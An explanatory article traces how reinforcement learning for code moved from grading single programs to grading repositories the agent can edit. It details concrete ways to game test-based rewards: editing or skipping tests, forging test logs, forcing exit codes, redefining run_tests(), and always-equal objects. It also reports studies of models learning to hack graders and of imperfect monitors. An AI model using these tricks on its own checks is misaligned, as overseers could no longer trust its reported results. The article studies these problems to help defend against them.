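# How reinforcement learning for code moved from grading single programs to grading repositories whose tests the agent can edit

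## Rewarding an answer and rewarding a state

Reinforcement learning for code trains a language model to program. The model writes code, another program runs tests on it, and the training procedure turns the results into a number, called the reward, and adjusts the model to make high-reward output more likely. Nobody has to read the code, so developers can repeat the cycle many times. Early systems, from about 2022, ran one finished program at a time against tests stored elsewhere. From 2024, developers increasingly trained agents, which are models that work for many steps inside a software project, opening files, editing them and running commands. The reward then depends on the state in which the agent leaves the project, which can include the tests. An agent that can edit the tests can make them pass by repairing the program or by changing the tests, and the final result may look the same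 either way.

### Tests, repositories and containers

A unit test is code that runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The manual for *unittest*, Python's built-in testing library, distinguishes the test case (a single check), the test suite (a collection of checks to run together) and the test runner (the program that runs them and reports the outcome). A runner typically prints a log for people and also returns an exit code, a small number for other programs to read, where zero means success. The manual, written with human programmers in mind, recommends keeping tests in a separate file from the code, partly because there is then "less temptation to change test code" to fit the program.

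A repository is a project's source code, tests and configuration, together with their history. Git, the usual tool for keeping that history, stores it as a set of linked commits. Each commit points to a snapshot of the whole repository and to the commits that came before it (Gui, 2026, *Coding or Cheating?*). Comparing two snapshots gives a patch, a text file listing the lines to add and remove. A container is an isolated software environment that holds a repository and everything needed to run it. SWE-bench, a benchmark built on repairs to real repositories, uses containers for grading because the same patch should get the same result on any machine (SWE-bench, *Evaluation Harness Reference*).

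Most repository tasks start from a repair that human programmers already made. The task builder returns the project to the commit before the repair, gives the agent a description of the problem, and keeps the tests that came with the repair. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) splits such a repair into a fix patch and a test patch, and accepts a task only if its tests fail with the test patch alone and pass once the fix patch is added. Fail-to-pass tests are those that the correct fix turns from failing to passing. Pass-to-pass tests passed before the fix and must still pass after it. Hidden tests are those the agent cannot see while it works, and mutable tests are those it can change before grading, either directly or through files that control them.

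### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy, a rule that chooses the next output or action. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first prompt to the reward. The model only turns text into text. The code around it, called the scaffold (Gui and many others say "harness"), gives it tools, runs the commands it requests and appends their output to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. The workspace consists of the files and running processes that the agent can read or change during the rollout.

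At the end of a rollout, a grader runs the tests and turns their results into a reward, often 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else. Training then raises the probability of what the policy did in high-reward rollouts. Gui notes that training therefore reinforces behaviour that satisfies the reward but violates its purpose, just as it reinforces a real solution.

### The reward in symbols

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, formally distinguish agentic training from the older kind. In the older kind, a rollout has one step, in which the model reads a prompt, emits a text a, and receives a score r(a). In the agentic kind, the environment has a state sₜ, the agent takes an action aₜ, and a new state sₜ₊₁ follows with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). Some actions only produce text, while others modify the environment. The policy maximises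 the expected sum of rewards over all steps, with later rewards discounted. If the only reward comes from tests at the end of the rollout, that sum has a single term.

For code, what matters is where the tests sit. Write y for the submitted answer, T for the tests and V for the grader. An **answer-only reward** is

R = V(y, T),

where T is fixed and nothing in y can alter it. Now let the actions a₁ to aₙ lead from a starting state s₀ to a final state sₙ. A **state-based reward** is

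R = V(sₙ).

The tests T are no longer a separate term in the formula, because the final state sₙ may contain them, along with their configuration and the program that runs them. The simplest case is in-place grading, in which the grader runs the tests in the same container where the agent worked. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) states that a reward based on the end state of a rollout is sound only if the agent can't reach the rewarded state without doing the task. An agent with a command line can often reach that state by altering or faking the test run.

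Clean-copy grading mixes the two. The grader compares sₙ with s₀, extracts the agent's patch p, applies it to a fresh copy of the repository and runs the tests there:

R = V(s₀ + p, T).

The grader receives only the text of the patch, not stray processes, altered system packages or files outside the repository. But the patch can change any file in the repository, so any edits to the tests carry over unless the grader discards them or overwrites them with its own copy of T. A patch can also add files that the test runner loads automatically. According to a comment in the grading code reproduced in SWE-bench's *Harness API*, a patch can print its own "PASSED" lines from such a file. The code therefore rejects a log that reports no failure if the test command exited with an error. A patch that also forced the exit code to zero would pass this check.

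Rollout length is a poor guide to whether a reward grades an answer or a state. An agent can work for hours and still receive an answer-only reward, as long as only text reaches the grader and that text cannot affect T.

### A check that anyone with the grader can run

The final state consists of the submitted source code, c, and everything else the agent could have changed, z, including test files, configuration, installed packages, the test runner, and the grader itself if the agent can reach it. If c stays fixed and replacing z with some z′ that the agent could also have produced changes the reward, then the reward depends on something other than the answer. This comparison is most useful when c is wrong, because a rise from 0 to 1 then means that the agent could have earned the reward without fixing the bug.

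The check relies on causal reasoning. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. Influencing an object can help an agent gain reward only if the object lies on a path of arrows from the agent's action to the reward. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues) takes a related approach, designing objectives that ignore one path by putting a baseline value on it, so that the agent's real decision affects the objective only through the other paths.

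A diagram with no path from action to tests to reward establishes that the agent has nothing to gain from changing the tests, but a diagram with such a path shows only that it might. By contrast, a single z′ that changes the reward in the check proves the dependence, but even if a hundred leave the reward unchanged, the next could still change it. A change in the reward does not prove that the agent cheated, because some changes are legitimate. If a task requires the agent to install a library, for example, the reward should fall when the library is missing.

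### A one-line bug and three graders

A repository might have two files. The first checks whether someone is an adult, defined as eighteen or older.

```python
# ages.py
def is_adult(age):
    return age > 18
```

```python
# test_ages.py
from ages import is_adult

def test_eighteen():
    assert is_adult(18)
```

The test fails, since 18 is not greater than 18. The repair is to write `>=` in place of `>`.

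Suppose the test runner is pytest, which is for Python, and every grader returns 1 if pytest exits with code 0 and 0 otherwise. The answer-only grader receives the text of `ages.py` and supplies its own test file. The in-place grader runs pytest in the agent's container. The clean-copy grader applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy, restores the original `test_ages.py` and runs pytest there.

| What the agent does | Answer-only | In-place | Clean-copy |
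|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Writes `>=` in `ages.py` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves the bug, changes the test to `assert not is_adult(18)` | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves the bug, deletes the test | 0 | 0 here, 1 in most real repositories | 0 |

The in-place grader fails the check because the reward goes from 0 to 1 between the first row and the third, although `ages.py` stays the same. An agent need not edit the assertion to get this reward. Python's testing tools let a programmer mark a test as skipped or as an expected failure. The manual's example of four skipped tests ends with "OK", and a test marked as an expected failure counts as a success when it fails.

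An agent that deletes the only test gains nothing, because pytest returns 5 when it finds no tests, according to its *Exit codes* documentation. But if the example also had a test that a forty-year-old is an adult, which already passes, the agent could delete the failing test, and pytest would run the remaining one and exit with 0.

A grader can close this gap by looking up every required test by name. SWE-bench's ordinary mode does this and counts a missing test as failed. It also counts a skipped fail-to-pass test as failed because, according to a comment in the code, a patch that made all of those tests skip would otherwise score as a full solution. The same code has a second mode, accompanied by a list of six JavaScript projects, in which only a reported failure counts against the patch and a missing test counts as a success. A separate rule in that mode discards runs with no sign that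 any test started, but it would not catch the deletion of one test among many. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep extending their own code, is stricter and gives zero to any step whose test group runs fewer cases than it declares.

The zeros in the clean-copy column depend on the grader restoring the test file. If it instead applied the whole patch to a fresh copy and ran the tests there, it would return 1 for the edited test, as the in-place grader does.

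### Weak tests and changed tests

The agent can also use an easier trick that no arrangement of containers will stop, which is to replace the body of the function with `return True`. The function then correctly classifies eighteen-year-olds as adults, but it classifies infants as adults too. All three graders return 1. The check finds nothing either, because the change in reward came from an edit to the source code, as it should. The fault is in the test, which tries only one age.

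Both this trick and the edited test are reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* divides it into reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a reward function that its designer specified badly, and reward tampering, in which the agent changes the reward function. Anthropic compares tampering to an employee who hacks into the payroll system and adds a zero to their own salary. Test tampering is the form of reward tampering found in repositories, where the agent changes tests, their configuration or the grader so that failing work counts as passing.

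In the 2019 paper's notation, the agent receives R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ is the reward function as implemented at that moment. The designer meant to give R(Sₜ; Θ★), where Θ★ is the intended reward function. In the example, S is `ages.py` and Θ is the test and the machinery that runs it. Writing `>=` raises the reward by changing S, while editing the assertion raises it by changing only Θ. Writing `return True` also changes S, and it succeeds because Θ did not match Θ★ from the start.

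Everitt and colleagues also describe a form of tampering that leaves the reward function intact but corrupts the information going into it. In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination and stops driving. Forged "PASSED" lines in a test log fit this description well. The border with gaming is blurred here. The paper excludes gaming from reward tampering at the outset but later calls this input tampering a specific variety of gaming. The division is clearer in practice for someone building a grader. More and better tests defeat `return True`, but they don't stop an agent from rewriting them. Moving the tests out of the agent's reach prevents the rewriting but doesn't improve weak tests. The Qwen Team instead distinguish wrong solutions that pass because the tests happen to be poor from hacking, in which the agent actively exploits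 an opening. Their list of openings includes fetching the real fix from the internet, which leaves the tests untouched and produces correct code.

A small experiment by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter shows why reward is a poor measure for detecting tampering. Their agent moved around a grid containing diamonds, which the designers wanted it to collect, and a larger number of rocks. It could also push a word that set which of the two earned reward. A standard reinforcement-learning agent soon learned to push the word and collect rocks, which earned it more reward but far fewer diamonds. To remove the incentive to tamper, the researchers had the agent evaluate its plans with the reward function in place when it chose, so that changing the function later brought no gain.

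Clean-copy grading is similar in that it judges the final code by the tests as they stood at the start, but it does this by isolating the original tests from the agent, without changing what the agent is trying to maximise. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation can keep working indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

Under their definition, tampering exists only relative to what the designer intended, so inspecting the environment's mechanics cannot identify it. If the rule had been that people count as adults when they are *over* eighteen, `ages.py` would have been right, and changing the test to `assert not is_adult(18)` would have been the correct fix.

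## Single programs tested in a separate sandbox, 2022 to 2024

To reward a model for working code, researchers needed an automatic way to tell whether code works. Many at first compared the model's program with a human solution, often using BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the short runs of words two texts share.

### From similar text to passing tests

A similarity score can rank a faulty program above a correct one. If the reference body of an `is_adult` function is `return age >= 18`, the faulty `return age > 18` differs from it by one character, while the correct `return not age < 18` looks less like it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that the BLEU similarity scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily in the output of Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. Programs that behaved differently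 from the reference often scored higher than programs that behaved the same. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) reports a similar overlap in code translation, where programs scoring above 0.9 frequently failed and programs below 0.7 often worked. Researchers nevertheless returned to similarity later, as a reward for repository patches.

Chen and colleagues instead counted a program as correct if it passed a set of unit tests. They wrote HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 small Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Scoring meant running code that nobody had read, so they built a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop untrusted programs from damaging the host machine, persisting on it or sending data out. Its main component, gVisor, emulates the host's resources so that a container does not use them directly, and firewall rules blocked nearly all network traffic. Such a sandbox protects the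 host, but if the tests run inside it alongside the program, the program may still be able to alter the code that grades it.

### CodeRL

Most earlier reinforcement learning for program synthesis had stayed within small special-purpose languages. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, applied it to Python. The model reads a problem statement D and writes a program W, one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. That program is the whole answer. The grader then runs it on the problem's tests and assigns a return r(W):

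| Outcome | r(W) |
|---|---|
| The program does not compile | −1.0 |
| It crashes when run | −0.6 |
| It fails at least one test | −0.3 |
| It passes every test | +1.0 |

A program that fails one test out of twenty gets the same −0.3 as a program that fails all twenty.

Training uses a policy gradient, a rule for changing the model's parameters according to the return. In its simplest form the update is

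g = r(W) · Σₜ ∇ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁, D),

where p is the probability that the model gave to token wₜ, and ∇ log p is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more likely. A positive return raises the probability of every token in the program and a negative return lowers it.

This estimate is noisy, so Le and colleagues subtract the return of a baseline program B, which the model writes by taking its most probable token at each step. If B does not compile and W compiles but fails a test, the difference is −0.3 − (−1.0) = +0.7, so training makes W more likely even though it is faulty.

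A single misplaced space can break a Python program, and the simple update blames every token for it equally. Le and colleagues therefore train a second, smaller model, called the critic, to predict which of the four outcomes the tests will produce. At each token, the critic's probability for the outcome that actually occurred becomes a weight q(wₜ):

g = (r(W) − r(B)) · Σₜ q(wₜ) ∇ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁, D).

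Because q lies between 0 and 1, the critic can shrink a token's share of the update but cannot reverse its direction, which is determined by the test results for W and B.

The main experiments used APPS, a set of 10,000 problems from coding websites, with about 21 tests per problem. Half of the problems were for training. Le and colleagues first trained CodeT5, a model with 770 million parameters, to imitate human solutions, then compared several ways to continue training it. The scores are pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of k programs passes every test.

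| Training after the imitation stage | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| More imitation | 1.50 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1.64 | 2.56 |
| Both, with equal weight | 2.20 | 3.10 |

Reinforcement learning helped only when combined with imitation, and it raised pass@1 from 2.00 to 2.20 percent, or about ten more of the 5,000 test problems. Pass@1 fell to 1.36 percent without the baseline and to 1.62 percent without the critic.

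The headline gain was larger. With a thousand programs per problem, the full system solved 20.98% of APPS, against 17.63% for GPT-J, a model about eight times its size that had learned from APPS by imitation alone. Much of that lead came from a test-time procedure, without which the system solved 17.78%. The procedure ran the programs on the examples in the problem statement, rewrote the later parts of those that passed, and sent failed programs that looked promising to a separate repair model.

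The trained model also did well on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises it had not trained on. It solved 63.0% of them within 80 attempts, compared with 61.4% for a 137-billion-parameter model that had trained on MBPP.

### Where the tests sit

An APPS program reads its input as text and prints its answer. Each test consists of an input and the expected output. The grader runs the program on the input and compares what it prints with the expected output. The model runs nothing and has no command line or files to edit, so its part in the rollout ends with the last token of the program. Programming contests had long worked the same way. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes how a competitor sends a program to a server, which runs hidden tests and reports whether the program passed them all.

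This is the answer-only reward R = V(y, T), where y is the program and T is the stored tests. The formula holds even if the model can see the tests. MBPP prompts include the three assertions the program must satisfy, and Le and colleagues warn that a model might hard-code them with an if-statement. Like `return True` in the `is_adult` example, this would exploit weak tests without changing them.

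### Generated tests

Reinforcement learning for code needs problems with tests, and these were scarce. MBPP, for example, has only 374 training problems. In *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023), Gorinski, Zimmer and colleagues made more such problems by running EvoSuite, a program that writes tests for existing code, on 100,000 Java functions from public repositories. For each function, they kept only the description, the signature and the tests, which they converted to Python. They had 2,229 problems left after discarding functions with fewer than two tests, functions whose tests all had the same outcome, and problems that their starting model could not solve in 100 attempts. EvoSuite derives the expected outputs from the existing code, so a bug in that code can become part of the required behaviour.

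They also gave partial credit. A program that compiled received

R = 50 · √(tests passed / all tests),

and one that did not compile received −10. With four tests, passing the first earns 25 points and passing the other three adds only 25 more.

The starting model solved 22.0% of MBPP's test problems when it always chose its most probable token. Training on MBPP's own tests raised this to 28.6%, but training on the generated tests alone left it at 21.8%. Combining the two and giving the generated tests less weight produced the best result, 29.2%, which is three more problems out of 500 than with MBPP's own tests alone. The generated tests helped more on HumanEval, where adding them at full weight raised pass@100 from 40.2% to 45.9%, although that benchmark is small. Gorinski and colleagues also trained the same starting model with CodeRL's method and reached 25.2% on MBPP. They attribute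 most of CodeRL's original improvement to its test-time procedure, which fits the APPS figures.

EvoSuite, a test-generation program, wrote these tests before training began. The model being trained could not edit them, just as it could not edit tests written by people.

### Several attempts at fixed tests

In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama models to use test results while solving a problem. The model writes a complete program and the scaffold runs it on a few public tests. If any test fails, the scaffold adds the results to the conversation, including the input, the expected output and what the program printed, and prompts the model for another complete program. The rollout ends when a program passes the public tests or after the third attempt. The grader then runs private tests. It gives +1 if the final program passes every public and private test and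 −1 if it fails any. A response without valid code reduces the reward by 0.2, and a further penalty discourages large changes from the starting model.

Keeping some tests private discourages the model from copying expected outputs from the feedback into its next program. Such a program would pass the public tests and end the rollout, but would probably then fail the private ones and receive a reward of −1.

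On CodeContests, the collection of competition problems assembled for AlphaCode, training raised the share of test problems solved within three attempts from 10.5% to 16.0% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 27.5% to 40.1% for one with 70 billion. Other results suggest that the models learned to use test feedback. The larger model reached only 32.9% when trained on single attempts and given three at test time. The smaller one reached 10.9% when it made three attempts in training without seeing test results. When Gehring and colleagues showed trained models feedback from an unrelated problem, the models repaired far fewer programs.

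In RLEF, the state that changes from one step to the next is a conversation. Each attempt adds text to it but leaves nothing on the grader's machine that the next attempt could use. Replacing the two earlier attempts while keeping the final program the same would not change the test verdict. It could change the total reward slightly, because an earlier attempt without valid code reduces the reward by 0.2.

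| Tests | Can the model see them? | Do they affect the reward or score? | Can the model edit them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS tests outside the problem statement | No | Yes | No |
| MBPP assertions | Yes | Yes | No |
| RLEF public tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| RLEF private tests | No | Yes | No |

### Wrong programs that pass

The main known fault of these systems was that wrong programs could pass the tests. For the AlphaCode study, DeepMind's researchers looked at several datasets. From each, they took 50 problems that a model had solved according to the tests, and read one passing program per problem. They found that 60% of those programs were wrong on APPS, where CodeRL trained, and 30% on HumanEval. The model had made up to 10,000 attempts at each APPS problem, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass, so the rate for a single attempt could be lower. But reinforcement learning also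 samples repeatedly, and it makes the model more likely to repeat whatever passes, including wrong programs.

Having many tests does not help if they all check similar things. Gorinski and colleagues compare two functions for Fibonacci numbers that differ only in whether they stop at `n == 0` or `n <= 0`. Both pass tests at 0, 8 and 12, but the one that stops at `n == 0` crashes on negative numbers.

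For CodeContests, the DeepMind team made new tests by altering existing inputs, for example adding one to a number or swapping characters. They kept an altered input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it. They also removed validation and test problems with too few tests or only one expected output, so that a program could not pass by always printing "YES". These changes cut the share of passing programs that were wrong from 62% to 4%, although 46% of passing programs were still wrong or too slow.

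The altered tests introduced the opposite error, rejecting correct programs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that in 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, solutions listed as correct failed the tests. Some problems allow several correct answers but their tests accept only one, and some altered inputs violate the problem's rules.

*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) dealt with invalid inputs by using two language-model agents. One writes a program that generates inputs, including awkward cases and very large ones. The other writes a program that checks each input against the problem's rules and reports violations, which the first agent then corrects. The new tests were more accurate than the old ones on 1.72 million human submissions whose correctness was known, mainly because they accepted more of the correct programs. A model with 32 billion parameters also did better in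 reinforcement learning with the new tests, which is more direct evidence that test quality matters for training. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) likewise reports better training with generated tests, but its comparison changed the sandbox as well as the tests, so it cannot separate their effects.

Stricter tests can still reject correct programs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests for one difficult problem reduced the share of wrong programs that passed from 20.28% to 3.00%, but also reduced the share of correct programs that passed from 100% to 80.52%. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) proposes choosing tests by which known faulty programs they catch, so that the suite covers different kinds of mistakes.

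### Other ways to compute the reward

Even with good tests, a designer must decide how to turn the results into a reward. Many newer systems sample a group of programs for each problem and reward each one relative to the group's average. If the reward is all-or-nothing and no program passes every test, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed is meant to avoid this, but *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable gain from it across three models. In the main comparison, pass@1 rose from 40.6% to 40.9%, but pass@16 fell from 57.6% to 55.6%. The fraction of tests passed was a poor guide to how close a program was to being correct, because a program could score well by overfitting to the tests, while one that needed only a small fix could score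 badly.

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, asked whether training needs to run the code. They compared five rewards: whether the answer contained extractable code, whether the code parsed, its score from Pylint (a program that checks for likely defects without running the code), its similarity to a reference solution, and the fraction of tests it passed. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,438 hard problems. Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder write from left to right, while DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many steps. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval problems that each model solved on its first attempt.

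| Model | Before training | Tests | Pylint | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 88.4 | 91.5 | 85.4 | 86.6 |
| Seed-Coder | 84.8 | 84.8 | 85.4 | 84.1 |
| DiffuCoder | 65.2 | 59.1 | 67.7 | 68.9 |
| Dream-Coder | 70.1 | 68.3 | 73.8 | 64.0 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that Pylint is the better reward for three of the four models, but some of the differences are too small to support this. Pylint's advantage for Seed-Coder on HumanEval is one problem out of 164, and all runs used the same random seed. The test reward also improved all four models on MBPP. The diffusion models' losses on HumanEval are harder to dismiss, since DiffuCoder solved ten fewer problems after training on test results than before.

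Pylint cannot check whether a program solves the problem, so it would give `age > 18` and `age >= 18` the same score. But it can still distinguish between programs when all of them fail the tests, which happens often on hard problems. Using similarity as a reward raised DiffuCoder's HumanEval score but cut its score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of newer problems, from 13.4% to 7.1%.

Combining rewards did not reliably help either. Adding the reward for extractable code to the test reward lowered DiffuCoder's HumanEval score further, from 59.1% to 47.6%. Running the tests also roughly doubled training time for the two left-to-right models, compared with checking only that the code could be extracted and parsed.

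## Single programs that change their own grader

Pylint and similarity metrics can score a program without running it, but a test has to run it. While it runs, the program can do whatever the operating system permits, which may include changing the tests or the files they rely on. An answer-only reward can therefore come to depend on the state the program leaves behind, even though the model has only written one piece of text and never used a command line.

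### GenProg and the missing target files

Researchers in automated program repair ran into this problem well before CodeRL. Their system GenProg makes many altered copies of a faulty program, runs each copy on tests written by people, and breeds the next generation from the copies that pass the most. The number of tests passed guides GenProg's search much as a reward guides training. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes GenProg as an existence proof that a computer could generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs.

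*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. One GenProg experiment scored programs by how close their output was to the ideal output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, though they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted all the ideal-output files when it ran. The test code treated the missing files as a perfect match, so that program and all its peers received full marks.

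GenProg also surprised researchers without changing any files. Given a faulty sorting program to repair, it made the program always return an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. When researchers limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses none. Like `return True` in the `is_adult` example, these programs exploited a badly specified score.

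Grading code can also be wrong without any tampering. Researchers had reported that GenProg repaired 55 bugs, but for 37 of them no reported patch gave correct outputs even on the inputs in the test suite. Errors in the code that checked the patches had let them pass.

### Three ways to pass from inside the process

A simple Python grader loads the submitted program and the tests into one process, runs the tests and records a pass if no error occurs. Because the program shares memory with the grader, it can pass in at least three ways without solving the problem.

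- **Redefining the test function.** In Python, a later definition replaces an earlier one with the same name. If the grader loads its tests first and the submitted program second, the program can include its own function under the tests' name. The grader then calls the replacement, which may check nothing.
- **Ending the process early.** A program can stop its own process and choose the exit code. If it stops with code zero before the first check, a grader that looks only at the exit code records a pass.
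- **Changing how equality works.** Python lets programmers create new kinds of object and decide when they count as equal to other things. A program can return an object that counts as equal to everything, so that any comparison with the expected answer succeeds.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom deliberately left three exploits open in their training environments. The model could exit the program early, alter how equality was evaluated, or use a test configuration file to change pytest's report.

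Starting a separate process does not help if the program and the tests both run inside it. The program can still use all three routes and can influence the exit code that the process returns. The comparison has to happen outside that process. The program can run alone while another process checks what it prints, as in programming contests.

| What the program does | Tests run in its process | Another process compares its output |
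|---|---|---|
| Redefines the test function | Can pass | No effect on the comparison |
| Exits early with code zero | Can pass | Fails, because the output is missing |
| Returns an object equal to everything | Can pass | Fails, because the grader compares only text |
| Deletes the expected output | Can pass if it can reach the file | Can pass if it can reach the file |
| Hard-codes answers to known tests | Can pass | Can pass |

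The last two rows show the limits of this fix. Separate processes have separate memory, but they may still be able to write to the same files. A grader needs to keep the expected output where the program cannot access it, and to count a missing file or missing output as a failure. Running separate processes also doesn't prevent a program from hard-coding the answers.

When a problem asks for a function, extra code must convert the function's return value to text. A program might interfere with that conversion, but this would only change the answer it submits.

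Keeping the source code fixed while changing everything around it is harder here because the solution and the tampering are in the same file. A researcher can instead keep only the function that solves the problem and whatever it needs to run. If the reward then falls, it depended on something other than the solution.

### Learning to overwrite run_tests()

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduces an open-source coding environment that deliberately contains the redefinition fault. In early experiments there, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and tested it on 113 others. They turned off the model's reasoning mode so that it wrote its answers directly.

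Each prompt asked for a method in a class called `Solution` and mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate it. The prompt did not mention that the model's program could replace the grader's version of `run_tests()` by defining its own. The researchers thought a designer could easily allow this by mistake, by loading the tests before the model's code.

A program earned 3 points for passing and 0.5 for putting its code in the right format. The researchers also ran every program against the real tests and counted a program as reward hacking if it failed those but passed its own version of `run_tests()`.

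Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its answers. Each training step used 256 answers, so at that rate an attempt would appear about once every four steps. That was often enough for training to reinforce hacking, and after about 80 to 100 steps, hacking answers outnumbered correct ones in every run the researchers observed.

By the end of training, the model hacked 79% of the time on the test problems. In another 14% of answers, it solved the problem but still defined its own test function. A model trained without the loophole almost never hacked. The function's name in each test prompt came from a list of ten, so the model had learned more than just to write `run_tests`.

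Some of its replacement functions returned immediately, some printed results without checking them, and some tested only the easy examples from the problem statement. Others contained expected values that matched the program's wrong answers.

The model might have misread the prompt as a request to supply tests. To check this, the researchers tried one prompt explaining that `run_tests()` raises an error when a test fails, and another stating that a new definition would overwrite the grader's. The model learned to hack with both, though the rate fell to about 21% with the first. Confusion may therefore account for part of the 79%, but the researchers did only one run with each prompt.

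One outside user repeated the experiment with the released code and reproduced the behaviour. Another reported a run with almost none of it and did not find the cause.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, adapted the setup to two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. They chose models from late 2024 because developers did not yet routinely train models with this kind of reinforcement learning. The table compares models trained with and without the ability to overwrite the tests. The hacking rate comes from test problems with the loophole open, and the LeetCode score from problems with it closed.

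| Model | Loophole in training | Hacking rate | LeetCode pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | No | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |

Models that could pass by overwriting the tests earned inflated rewards and ended up much worse at solving problems than models trained without that option.

Wu and Tang saw the same pattern in all five runs of each model. During roughly the first ten steps, many answers overwrote the tests with a new function containing real assertions, which the program then failed. The models then mostly stopped doing this and tried to solve the problems until about step 25. After that, they went back to overwriting the tests, this time persistently, with functions that only printed a success message.

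Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking, but the early attempts may have been an ordinary coding habit that training later turned into an exploit. Programmers often add a few tests to their own code, and an answer with real assertions looks much the same.

### Penalties, screening and prompts

The researchers who trained Qwen3-4B also tested ways to stop the hacking. Most of these methods used a monitor, a program or model that flags suspected hacks during training. With a *penalty*, a flagged answer lost 3 points, the same number it gained by passing. With *screening*, training ignored flagged answers.

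The best possible monitor used the real tests to identify every hack. The researchers compared it with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and with a judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran each combination three times.

| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Hacking broke out with a penalty | Hacking broke out with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tests | 100% | 0 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs |
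| Probe | About 80% | 0 of 3 runs | 1 of 3 runs |
| Judge | About 50% | 0 of 3 runs | 2 of 3 runs |

With the perfect monitor, the models solved more problems than the model trained without a loophole, and the researchers could not explain why. Screening left a hacking rate of 0.9%, compared with almost zero with a penalty. Screening removed wrong answers that overwrote the tests but kept correct answers that also overwrote them, so the model continued learning to define the function.

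The judge flagged 85% to 95% of hacks, but it also flagged many honest answers. Its penalty prevented hacking but made the programming worse. Less accurate monitors were associated with lower coding scores. At the same monitor accuracy, screening harmed those scores slightly less than penalties did.

Accuracy alone did not determine whether hacking broke out. The researchers also took the perfect monitor and flipped enough of its labels to make it 90% accurate. With a penalty, hacking averaged 15% across three runs and broke out in one of them, although the less accurate probe had prevented it. The arithmetic of the penalty explains that failure. A successful hack earns 3.5 points. If the monitor catches a fraction d of hacks and subtracts p points each time, the average reward for hacking is

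3.5 − d · p.

An honest but wrong answer usually earns 0.5 for its format. With d = 0.9 and p = 3, hacking earns 0.8 on average, so training still reinforces hacking more than an honest failure. The penalty must exceed 3/d, or about 3.33 points, to make hacking earn less than an honest failure. A penalty of 4 would lower the average for hacking to −0.1, but it would also take more points from honest answers that the monitor flagged by mistake.

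Screening can also fail in other ways. In one run, the monitor flagged so many answers that few remained in each update, so the hacks it missed had a large effect. In another, the model's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens. The judge was much worse at spotting hacks in long answers, so the model may have learned to avoid detection by writing more.

In runs where models began hacking, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. This does not prove that the models learned to evade the monitors, because later tests on the same setup found that training on hacking answers changed the model's internal activations even when no probe was monitoring them.

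The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt encourages the unwanted behaviour and the test prompt does not. They hoped the model would learn to hack only when asked. Hacking rates were low in some runs, but in others the model learned the exploit almost completely. The prompt that best prevented hacking also reduced coding performance the most.

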